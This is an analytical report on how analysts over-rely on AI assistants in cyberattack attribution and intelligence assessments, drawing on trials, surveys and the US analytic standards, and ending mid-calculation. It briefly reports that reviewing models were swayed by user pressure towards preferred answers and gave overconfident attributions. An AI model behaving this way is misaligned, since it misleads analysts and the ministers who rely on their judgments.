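Anchoring is the tendency for later judgments to stay close to a first answer, whatever its source. Suppose the analyst would have put the probability that group X was responsible at 46% after reading the evidence alone. After first seeing the assistant's estimate of 90%, the analyst finds the evidence weaker than expected but lowers the figure only to 75%. A guess from a colleague or a newspaper could have had the same effect.

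Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by repeating an assistant's mistaken attribution in a report. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, an analyst may never check whether the attackers reached the pump controls if the assistant's report doesn't mention them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of both errors from older automation in settings such as aviation. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the outcome.

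Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that fits an existing belief. It occurs even without AI. For example, an analyst who suspects state B because of the border crisis may search the logs for group X's tools but never for group Y's. An AI assistant can make this worse, because asking it "what links this attack to group X?" tends to produce a list of links.

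Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. The utility's analyst would show it by ignoring a tool with an excellent record of spotting malicious files after seeing it make one silly mistake. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress and shot the plane down. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite failure. In 2003, errors by the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, partly because established practice was to default to the automated settings.

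These biases can be hard to tell apart when only the analyst's conclusion is visible. An analyst who reports "group X" may have anchored on the first name suggested, trusted the software too much, or suspected X all along. A researcher can separate the first two by giving some people the same advice from a human. If they follow it just as often as people who get it from software, automation bias does not explain the effect.

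### When trust is reasonable

An analyst who follows a wrong answer from an AI tool is not necessarily biased, because even a very accurate tool is sometimes wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures reliance only in cases where a person initially disagreed with the AI. In those cases, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switched to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejected.

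Suppose the utility's analyst and the assistant disagree on 40 yes-or-no findings, and the assistant is right on 30 of them. The analyst switches to the assistant's answer on 20 of those 30, and on 6 of the 10 where the assistant is wrong. Over-reliance is 60%, under-reliance is 33%, and the analyst ends up with 24 right answers. A colleague who always switched would have an over-reliance of 100% but 30 right answers. Always switching is the more reasonable policy unless the analyst can tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

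How much an analyst should trust a tool depends on its record at the task in hand. GPT-5, for instance, was far better at sorting alerts than at naming threat groups. An analyst who believes an assistant's attribution because it has been good at sorting alerts is showing automation bias, even if the attribution turns out to be right.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues measured how readily people follow wrong advice in a military task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy, volunteered from a compulsory course to take the test. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

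Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten main rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of the main rounds, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice was labeled as coming from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Whether the advice was right was random, regardless of the label.

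The results use several measures that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice (summary tables) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer after advice (main comparison) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| – advice labelled as tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| – advice labelled as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| – advice labelled as AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| – advice labelled as human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
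| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easy AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, share of easy AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows both give overall switching rates, but the rates in the second row are about half those in the first, and the paper does not explain why. Cadets switched less in both rows. Neither row measures bias, because both include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

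The rates for wrong advice are more informative. They cover only the easy rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The 9.0% for the public is 143 of 1,592 rounds, roughly the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, but the advice was right in about half of those. In the rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3%.

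Even these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong. During practice, the public was right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If they did equally well in the easy rounds, wrong advice made the public give up a right answer about 35% of the time, and the cadets about 11%. Some of the public's switching may have been reasonable, since 52% is close to guessing and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

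The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice probably counts everyone who did not switch, including people whose first answer already matched the advice, so it probably doesn't measure algorithm aversion. If all 718 cases were real rejections and about half of the 1,592 rounds had correct advice, people would have turned down nine in ten pieces of good advice, which seems implausible. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias therefore has little support.

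Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but labeling it an AI or a human made no significant difference. Neither label made a significant difference to the young public. By the test described above, the cadets were influenced mostly by receiving advice, not by automation. Kahn and colleagues read the cadets' attention to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the "tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest, so the cadets were responding to the description alone, and a vendor's false claim might have influenced them just as much.

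It is also unclear why the cadets were more resistant. They knew more about AI than the public, were more likely to study science or engineering, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned the other way. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped but say they cannot prove it. In their adjusted comparison, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it did not predict who followed wrong advice.

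### Does experience with AI help?

The 702 civilians came from a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. People with the lowest scores switched to the AI's advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

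Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this reading, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little experience trust it too much, and experienced people get it about right. The switching rates alone can't establish that, because they again mix good switches with bad ones. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly during practice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the switches between right and wrong answers were corrections, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

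The effect is modest, however. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the upper end of the curve is based on relatively few people. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong later switched to the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. An experienced investigator at the utility who has never used a chatbot may therefore resist a wrong attribution better than a chatbot enthusiast with no experience investigating attacks.

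### What security staff say about themselves

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed security professionals rather than cadets or members of the public. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they spoke to 25 people who work in security operations at 17 organisations, mostly in Europe: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models.

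Almost all of the interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks presented to them. They worried most about missed attacks. Several described how over-reliance might happen. Under time pressure, an analyst takes the model's answer as a shortcut. Junior staff trust it more because they know too little to question it. A model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong conclusion, so checking whether the reasoning makes sense won't reveal the error. One manager expected over-reliance to develop gradually, with people skipping a review once because the tool had worked well, then skipping it again until the model was making decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

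Some of those interviewed said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, but others thought models were most useful to junior staff. The people who use a model most may therefore be the least able to correct it, which is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on human review. Many interviewees wanted models to give reasons and sources so that they could check the answer, but one engineer pointed out that the reasoning can be sound even when the answer is wrong.

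These are mostly worries rather than observations. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output, but the interviews could not show how often this happened or whether it led to a missed attack. Participants may also have understated their own lapses, and the interviewers themselves had put over-reliance on the list of risks. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model.

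### Security analysts who received wrong verdicts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial at Microsoft in which 167 professional security analysts judged whether emails that employees had reported were malicious. One group of 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent and a short justification. A control group of 52 worked without AI, and a third group received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not see its verdicts.

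The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono created some by reversing some of its verdicts and adding plausible justifications. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly, plus one harmless email falsely labeled malicious and one malicious email falsely labeled harmless. The table shows how often analysts judged each of these four kinds correctly.

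| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", and right | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", and right | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", but wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Not malicious", but wrong | 54% | 83% |

The false alarm made no significant difference, but analysts who saw the false all-clear missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without AI. One likely reason is that an all-clear, unlike an alarm, gives an analyst nothing specific to check. Analysts who saw the verdicts also spent about 50% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

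The AI still helped over the whole queue. Given these rates and the number of emails of each kind, analysts with the AI's verdicts would judge about 21 of the 25 emails correctly, and analysts without them about 17. Nearly all of the gain would come from fewer false alarms, about three per queue instead of seven. Both groups would catch about four of the five malicious emails, because the AI's correct flags helped about as much as its false all-clear hurt.

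Whether the analysts trusted the agent too much depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Bono had told them that the agent's all-clears were right 95% of the time, which was true of the 20 cleared emails in each queue. On those 20, seeing the verdicts prevented about four false alarms and caused about 0.3 additional missed attacks, or one for every 14 false alarms avoided. That may be acceptable for ordinary spam, but the same trust would be excessive at the water utility, where one malicious email could let the attackers back in.

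In the trial, analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared. Microsoft's product would normally miss these because it closes emails that the agent judges harmless, without human review. Bono nevertheless argues that reviewing the closed emails would add little because analysts tend to agree with the agent. With an agent that detects 80% of malicious emails, Bono calculates that analysts would catch 70% of them under this procedure, compared with 79% without AI, although the difference is not statistically significant. But they would find about five times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would rise by 48%, or by 77% with an agent that made no mistakes.

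The trial tested Microsoft's own product, and each analyst saw only two wrong verdicts. But it used real emails and professional analysts, and it measured errors of omission, which the aircraft test could not.

### Help with reading programs

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) concerns work closer to malware analysis. Forty-eight people, half of them experts, each tried to reverse-engineer two programs, one with a language model and one without. The researchers scored how well participants understood each program and divided the score by the time taken.

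With a model, novices gained understanding about 98% faster and reached the experts' level. The experts did not improve significantly. They saved time on standard algorithms, which the models recognised well, but spent much longer on some of the custom code. This limitation matters because investigations often need to explain code that attackers wrote themselves.

The model did not change how many of the participants' 96 written reports contained a misunderstanding (ten with a model and ten without), but it did add a new type of mistake. Three participants each reported a nonexistent security flaw because the model had suggested it, even though they spent more than three times the average time on the functions in question. These tests took place in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may suggest fewer nonexistent flaws.

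Medical experts show a similar mix of gains and losses. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 errors made up about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent but seemed to make them larger. The 7% is not comparable with Bono's 46%, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

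More accurate tools may make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool can still let fewer errors through overall. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and people catch half of its errors, 5% of its outputs are uncaught errors. If a better tool is wrong 2% of the time and people catch only a fifth of its errors, the figure is 1.6%. But an analyst who has seen the tool succeed hundreds of times will be poorly prepared when it fails.

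### How confident wording changes reliance

The assistant at the utility also states how sure it is. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied less on hedged openings, although they ignored hedges more often in Japanese than in English. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people rely most on plain statements with no expression of confidence. An assistant that writes only "the attacker is group X" may therefore be more persuasive than one that says it is certain.

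Confident wording does not reliably indicate accuracy, so people can be wrong to follow it. In the same paper, about 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers to multiple-choice questions were wrong, as were 39% and 49% of those from two smaller models. All three models date from 2024.

A model's certainty also affects how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 0.25 points higher when the AI was very certain than when it was not, but only 0.14 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. The effect is small, but how certain the AI sounded influenced people's confidence more than whether it was right. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) likewise finds that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the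 AI's stated confidence, which can improve the calibration of an overconfident person. At the utility, an analyst could say "I'm fairly sure" because the assistant said "90%", and the government could then count the two as separate opinions.

Low AI confidence can prompt people to look more closely. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low AI confidence reduced clinicians' trust and agreement and made them take longer, while high confidence raised trust only slightly. But the models in Qian's tests on threat reports almost always gave confidence scores of 80 or more, so their scores would rarely have prompted a closer look.

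Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37% of questions correctly on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49%. Participants had heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many probably trusted it too little. Judging from the statistics, there were only about 27 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from explanations.

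Having an answer available can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used six obscure questions about films, chosen because a model was likely to invent answers to them. People who could consult a model were less willing to say they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they earned more for being accurate. Film trivia is very different from forensics, but "we don't know yet" is often the correct attribution on the first morning of an incident, and an assistant that always supplies a name may make it harder for analysts to say so.

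### From aircraft to attackers

The aircraft test is a poor guide to how often analysts would accept a wrong attribution. It had two possible answers and lasted seconds, and in the easy rounds the screen showed the evidence needed to answer correctly. The utility case has many suspects, some unknown, and no picture to compare them with. An investigation also lasts longer and involves more people, which gives someone a chance to object.

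The aircraft test differs from attribution work in ways that suggest it understates the problem. In the larger survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the hard rounds, where one of the three features was hidden. Attribution is more like those rounds. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may protect against anchoring, while an analyst who opens the assistant's report first has no earlier answer to defend.

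The biggest difference is feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used only an AI's confidence score to predict whether its answer was right. They learned to adjust for scores that were systematically too high or too low. An analyst who sorts emails can learn the same way when someone later finds out which ones were malicious.

Analysts get few such lessons from attribution. The US government did not charge anyone over the Olympic Destroyer attack until more than two and a half years later, and many attacks never get a confirmed answer. Suppose the assistant's "90%" attributions are right only 60% of the time. Over twenty confirmed cases, the analyst would see about 12 right answers instead of 18 and would probably notice. At two confirmed cases a year, collecting twenty would take a decade, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then.

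Without feedback of their own, analysts have to depend on what others tell them about the tool. Paying attention to testing, as the cadets did, would help analysts at the utility only if someone had tested the assistant on attribution, not just on phishing emails.

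## Intelligence assessments written with AI

If state A's government wants to respond to the attack on the water utility, it will ask an intelligence agency who was responsible. The agency combines the utility's findings with its own secret evidence and writes an assessment for ministers. US agencies separately rate how likely an important judgment is to be true and how well the evidence supports it. The assistant's "90% confident" is a single number that a reader can mistake for either rating.

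### Likelihood and analytic confidence

In 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) recounts how Congress responded with a 2004 law on the quality of analysis. The resulting rules are called Intelligence Community Directive 203. Their current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

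Likelihood is the chance that something happened or will happen. The directive gives analysts two sets of terms for it and discourages them from mixing the two.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
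| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analytic confidence is a rating of the basis for a judgment, usually high, moderate or low. It depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the subject. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion.

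Two judgments can have the same likelihood but different confidence. On the first morning of an incident, analysts may give group X a roughly even chance of being responsible because they have seen only one matching tool. Three months later, they may still give X an even chance, but now because intercepted messages and server records have ruled out everyone except X and its rival Y. A single new clue could completely change the first estimate, so the government has good reason to wait at that point, but waiting would probably gain it less after three months.

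Agencies have struggled to keep likelihood and confidence ratings apart. According to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, the directive never defined the confidence levels, and agencies disagreed on the criteria. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and sentences that contained both ratings confused senior readers. The ratings also overlap, because weak sources should affect both. In the paper's example of a nonsensical pairing, analysts say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgment.

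### Two ways to misread "90% confident"

A hurried analyst might treat the assistant's 90% as a likelihood, which falls in the "very likely" range, and write, "Group X was very likely responsible." The analyst might instead treat it as analytic confidence, where 90% suggests the top rating, and write, "We have high confidence that group X was responsible." A minister reading the first version can see that there is still some chance of a mistake. The second suggests that the agency has good sources, probably several, so the minister has less reason to ask for more evidence.

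The assistant's number justifies neither version. The assistant had not assessed the quality of its sources, and no record of past attributions showed that its 90% answers were right nine times in ten. In the earlier calculation, the matching tool supported a probability of only 46%. An assessment that followed the directive might read: "There is a roughly even chance that group X was responsible. We have low confidence in this judgment because it relies on one tool that other attackers also use." The claim that X works for state B would need its own likelihood and confidence level.

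Asking the assistant to rate likelihood and confidence separately would fix only the format, because the model would still generate both ratings as text. The confidence rating would be especially hard to check. A researcher can compare many 90% likelihoods with what turned out to be true, but no later event shows that "moderate confidence" was the right rating.

### What agencies do with generative AI

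The CIA plans to build AI assistants, which it calls "coworkers", into its analysts' software over the next few years. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that they would help draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes that report as fully autonomous and says the assistants will also help verify findings. Ellis expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

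CIA Director John Ratcliffe also promised wide adoption of AI in June. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct its course as it went, but that only people could decide which path to follow. Neither statement specifies how closely a person must check an AI-drafted judgment. According to Insurance Journal (2026), President Trump's 2026 memo on AI for national security agencies also did not directly settle how much human involvement the tools require.

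Refusing to use AI also has risks. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. They argue that analysts who cannot search all the available material may miss important patterns, which would breach the British standard of comprehensive analysis. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns that US intelligence agencies could become obsolete if they do not change how they work.

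An assistant that compares drafts with standards could probably catch a missing alternative explanation or a sentence that combines a likelihood with a confidence level. Checking whether the judgment is sound is harder. When Qian asked a model to review its own extractions from threat reports, the model accepted more than nine in ten of the wrong items that appeared in the text.

Pressure from the user can also change a reviewing model's conclusions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular answer. During the border crisis, an analyst who already suspects state B could apply such pressure just by how they word a question. An agency that chose its model for accuracy alone might get one that is easily swayed.

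In June 2026, a US intelligence researcher argued in the CIA's journal that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because the text sounds authoritative. Earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data, but generative AI also proposes hypotheses and shapes how analysts frame a problem. It can produce many convincing but wrong explanations and steer analysts towards the most common interpretation. Junior analysts may also lose the discussions with mentors that teach them to judge evidence.

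The article makes its argument without an experiment. Bono's trial supports part of that argument, since security analysts who saw a false all-clear missed more malicious emails than those who worked without AI. But the trial did not test whether AI narrows the range of explanations that intelligence analysts consider or weakens the training of junior staff.

### Testing models against analytic standards

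McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, proposed criteria for testing an AI tool against two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. One requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and the other requires them to consider alternatives. Under McMahon's criteria, the tool must cite its sources, show which words come from them and add no meaning of its own.

Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. If an AI tool summarises this as the suspect driving "evasively", it replaces an observation with an interpretation. The tool may suggest that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance, but it must label this as an interpretation and cite a source on what evasive driving looks like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool must revise its conclusion.

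When the tool presents an alternative, it must also include the reasons that alternative is weaker than its main judgment. Rani and Shukla's attribution system would not have met this requirement when it ranked APT29 above APT28, because it gave much the same reasons for both.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a research question from a US Air Force unit about how to verify that a model's summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources. It lists these qualities as criteria for an experiment and does not report results.

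*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed existing research against a similar standard. The standard required that every claim have a traceable source, that confidence be calibrated, that disagreements between sources be visible, and that an analyst check the result for errors and hostile content. None of the reviewed papers showed a language model system that fully met it. In one evaluation, models could produce structured drafts during triage and search, but none wrote an acceptable report on a complex attribution. They had trouble distinguishing attackers with overlapping TTPs and expressing confidence in a way that helped readers.

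That evaluation covers the same three stages as Chen and colleagues' benchmark, so the review may not be independent evidence. Chen and colleagues also tested models that are now old. The review shows that researchers had not demonstrated reliable AI-written assessments by mid-2026, but current models may be able to produce them.

### An experiment with military intelligence students

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI tool affected a task close to attribution. Twenty-nine German soldiers had 30 minutes to prepare information for a commander about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun, a town in Syria. The soldiers were students on an intelligence master's course, not experienced analysts. The United States, Britain, France and Germany blamed the Syrian air force for the attack, while Syria, Russia and Iran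 said that conventional bombs had hit an insurgent gas store or factory.

All the soldiers worked from the same 50 news articles, about a third of which were unrelated to the attack. Fourteen soldiers had a tool that answered questions with references, summarised articles and highlighted names and places. The other 15 had only a keyword search. Nitzl and colleagues compared the soldiers' answers with those of seven experienced analysts, who had no AI and no time limit.

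| Measure | With AI tool | Without AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on questions about the attack | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Average distance from experts' probability ratings (lower is better) | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Average distance from experts' confidence ratings (lower is better) | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The tool clearly helped with the questions about the attack. It also brought the soldiers' probability ratings closer to the experts', but this effect was barely statistically significant. Confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there is no sign that the tool made the soldiers overconfident.

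The gains came mainly from questions with short, factual answers. The tool made no significant difference on questions that required longer arguments about ambiguous information, which are more like deciding who ordered an attack. The experiment also measured whether answers agreed with those of experts, not whether they were true. The researchers did not plant any false answers in the tool, so the results do not show whether the soldiers would have noticed a confident error.

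Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI can save time, because the experts took almost four hours on average. But the soldiers had to stop after 30 minutes, and both groups left more questions unsolved towards the end. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the tool would let someone do the experts' work faster.

The soldiers used NATO's probability scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90%. An 85% judgment is "likely" on that scale but "very likely" under the US directive. A finding can therefore sound more or less certain when it passes between allies, even if the probability stays the same.

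### Forecasting world events

Forecasting contests provide strong evidence that AI can produce useful probabilities. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, on questions from May to August. The forecasters led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. The result is for ten systems combined, so a single assistant might do worse.

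These results make it hard to dismiss a probability merely because a model produced it. But in forecasting, someone eventually records the answer to each question. On January 1, it will be clear whether state A publicly blamed state B by December 31, though it may never be clear whether state B ordered the attack. The first answer doesn't settle the second question, because state A might stay silent for diplomatic reasons or blame the wrong state.

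Developers can't use past attributions to correct a system's probabilities if they don't know who was actually responsible. The evidence also differs from that used in forecasting, because some of it may be secret or planted. General forecasting skills, such as starting from a sensible prior and adjusting it as evidence arrives, could still carry over to attribution.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes indirect tests for estimates that nobody can check against an outcome, such as the probability that an attacker will move from reconnaissance to an attack. One test checks calibration on similar questions with known answers. Another checks whether adding relevant evidence moves an estimate in the right direction and removing it moves the estimate back towards the prior. A system must pass both tests, though passing does not prove its estimates right. Agreement with independent experts provides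 further support.

Investigators at the utility could run the sensitivity test on the first morning. Removing the matching tool from the evidence should lower the assistant's probability for group X from 46% towards the prior of 30%, and adding five articles that only repeat the match should not raise it.

The calibration test would be harder to run. Attributions with known answers often come from cases where an attacker made a mistake or prosecutors obtained unusually good evidence, so they may be easier than typical attributions. The answers may also have been in a model's training data.

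### How certainty can grow on the way up

A finding can become more certain as it moves through government, even if nobody adds any evidence. The table traces an invented example from the utility.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Analyst's notes | "Roughly even chance that X did it. Low confidence: one matching tool, which others also use." |
| AI summary for managers | "Technical evidence links the attack to X." |
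| Second agency's report | "Partner reporting links the attack to X." |
| Briefing for ministers | "Two agencies and three AI tools attribute the attack to X." |

Caveats were dropping out of intelligence assessments long before agencies used language models. Hughes and colleagues cite the Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which found that several key prewar judgments did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the alternatives analysts considered and their doubts about sources usually "do not travel with the document". It also argues that AI could help by keeping a searchable record of each step in the analysis.

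Hughes and colleagues recommend reducing a model's technical measures, such as its error rates, to two ratings, one for accuracy and one for past consistency. Analysts would then combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence, which would help determine the wording of the assessment. Ministers need something simple because they have little time, but a single rating can't show whether a problem came from a weak source or an unreliable model. Hughes and colleagues therefore want further detail to be available on request.

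Evidence that AI summaries remove caveats is indirect. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed the sentiment of the original material in 26% of cases, averaged across the models tested. People were also 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the original. But a change of sentiment is not the same as a missing caveat, and the study did not test intelligence assessments, so the effect on them is an inference.

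The tool in the German experiment reduced each paragraph to one sentence, mostly by leaving out parts of sentences. This could easily remove caveats such as "possibly" or "according to one company", because the sentence still makes sense without them. The soldiers rated these summaries as the tool's most useful feature. The experiment did not measure whether the summaries omitted any caveats.

Circular reporting occurs when one report repeats another and a reader takes the repetition for independent confirmation, as could happen with the news coverage of Anthropic's GTG-1002 attribution. Hughes and colleagues warn that AI could make this worse if one model's output becomes another's input. They present this as a risk, not something they observed, so it is also an inference that AI-written intelligence would have this effect.

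Qian's test with added false sentences gives more direct evidence that AI tools can agree because they read the same source. Two models both accepted the same false vulnerability in 43 of 45 reports, and they must have agreed on the same wrong organisation in at least 31. Government tools with access to different secret evidence might agree less often, but Qian's results do not cover them.

Senior officials may resist this growth in certainty. Hughes and colleagues ran an exercise in which 16 British officials received fictional AI-based intelligence about election security. They examined it more critically than they typically would other intelligence and wanted corroboration before taking high-stakes action. They also trusted AI more to detect events than to determine their causes, which suggests they might be wary of an AI attribution.

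The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. Hughes and colleagues expect such caution to fade as AI becomes familiar. The officials also knew which intelligence came from AI, but most people in the study thought a final assessment would usually need to say only that AI had been used. A minister reading such a note would not know whether a model had translated a document or named group X.

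## Whether a wrong attribution could lead to escalation

Suppose that group X had nothing to do with the attack on the water utility, but state A's ministers read that "two agencies and three AI tools" blame it. They might escalate, which means responding in a way that raises the conflict to a more severe level, for example by bombing a military base in state B. The argument that an AI tool's error could lead to this has five premises:

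1. A wrong finding reaches the country's leaders.
2. It reaches them with too much certainty.
3. The leaders act on it.
4. Their response is severe.
5. Any correction comes too late.

All five premises have to hold, so escalation can be unlikely even if each one is plausible. If each had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, one wrong finding in 32 would lead to escalation. At 20% each, it would be one in 3,125. Nobody has measured these chances, and they aren't independent, because leaders who feel certain are more likely to act and less likely to keep checking.

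### From the investigators to the leaders

Wrong findings about cyberattacks reached officials and the public before investigators had language models. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a 2018 case in which the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to break into its voter database. The party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) mentions a false alarm at a Florida water plant, where an employee's mistake was reported in the news as a major cyberattack.

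Such a finding normally passes through intelligence agencies with their own sources before it reaches a cabinet. If state A's agency has intercepted messages in which group Y discusses the attack, it can reject the utility's attribution to X. But the agency may have no such messages by morning, and its own AI tools may rely on the same threat reports as the utility's assistant.

Agencies can also make a finding sound more certain by dropping caveats from one document to the next. Ministers as wary of AI-based intelligence as the British officials in Hughes and colleagues' exercise might still doubt the finding, but only if they knew it came from AI.

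People outside the government can raise doubts too. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony, security experts were sceptical until the FBI provided more evidence (Edwards, 2017). A government that wants allies to join its response has to persuade such people, which takes time. If a government plans to act alone and overnight, their doubts will come too late to affect its decision.

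### When a response is worth the risk

Leaders who receive an uncertain attribution have to weigh the benefit of hitting the right party against the harm of hitting the wrong one. Suppose that a correct response gains 1, a response against the wrong party costs 9, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the accused state is guilty, the expected value of responding is

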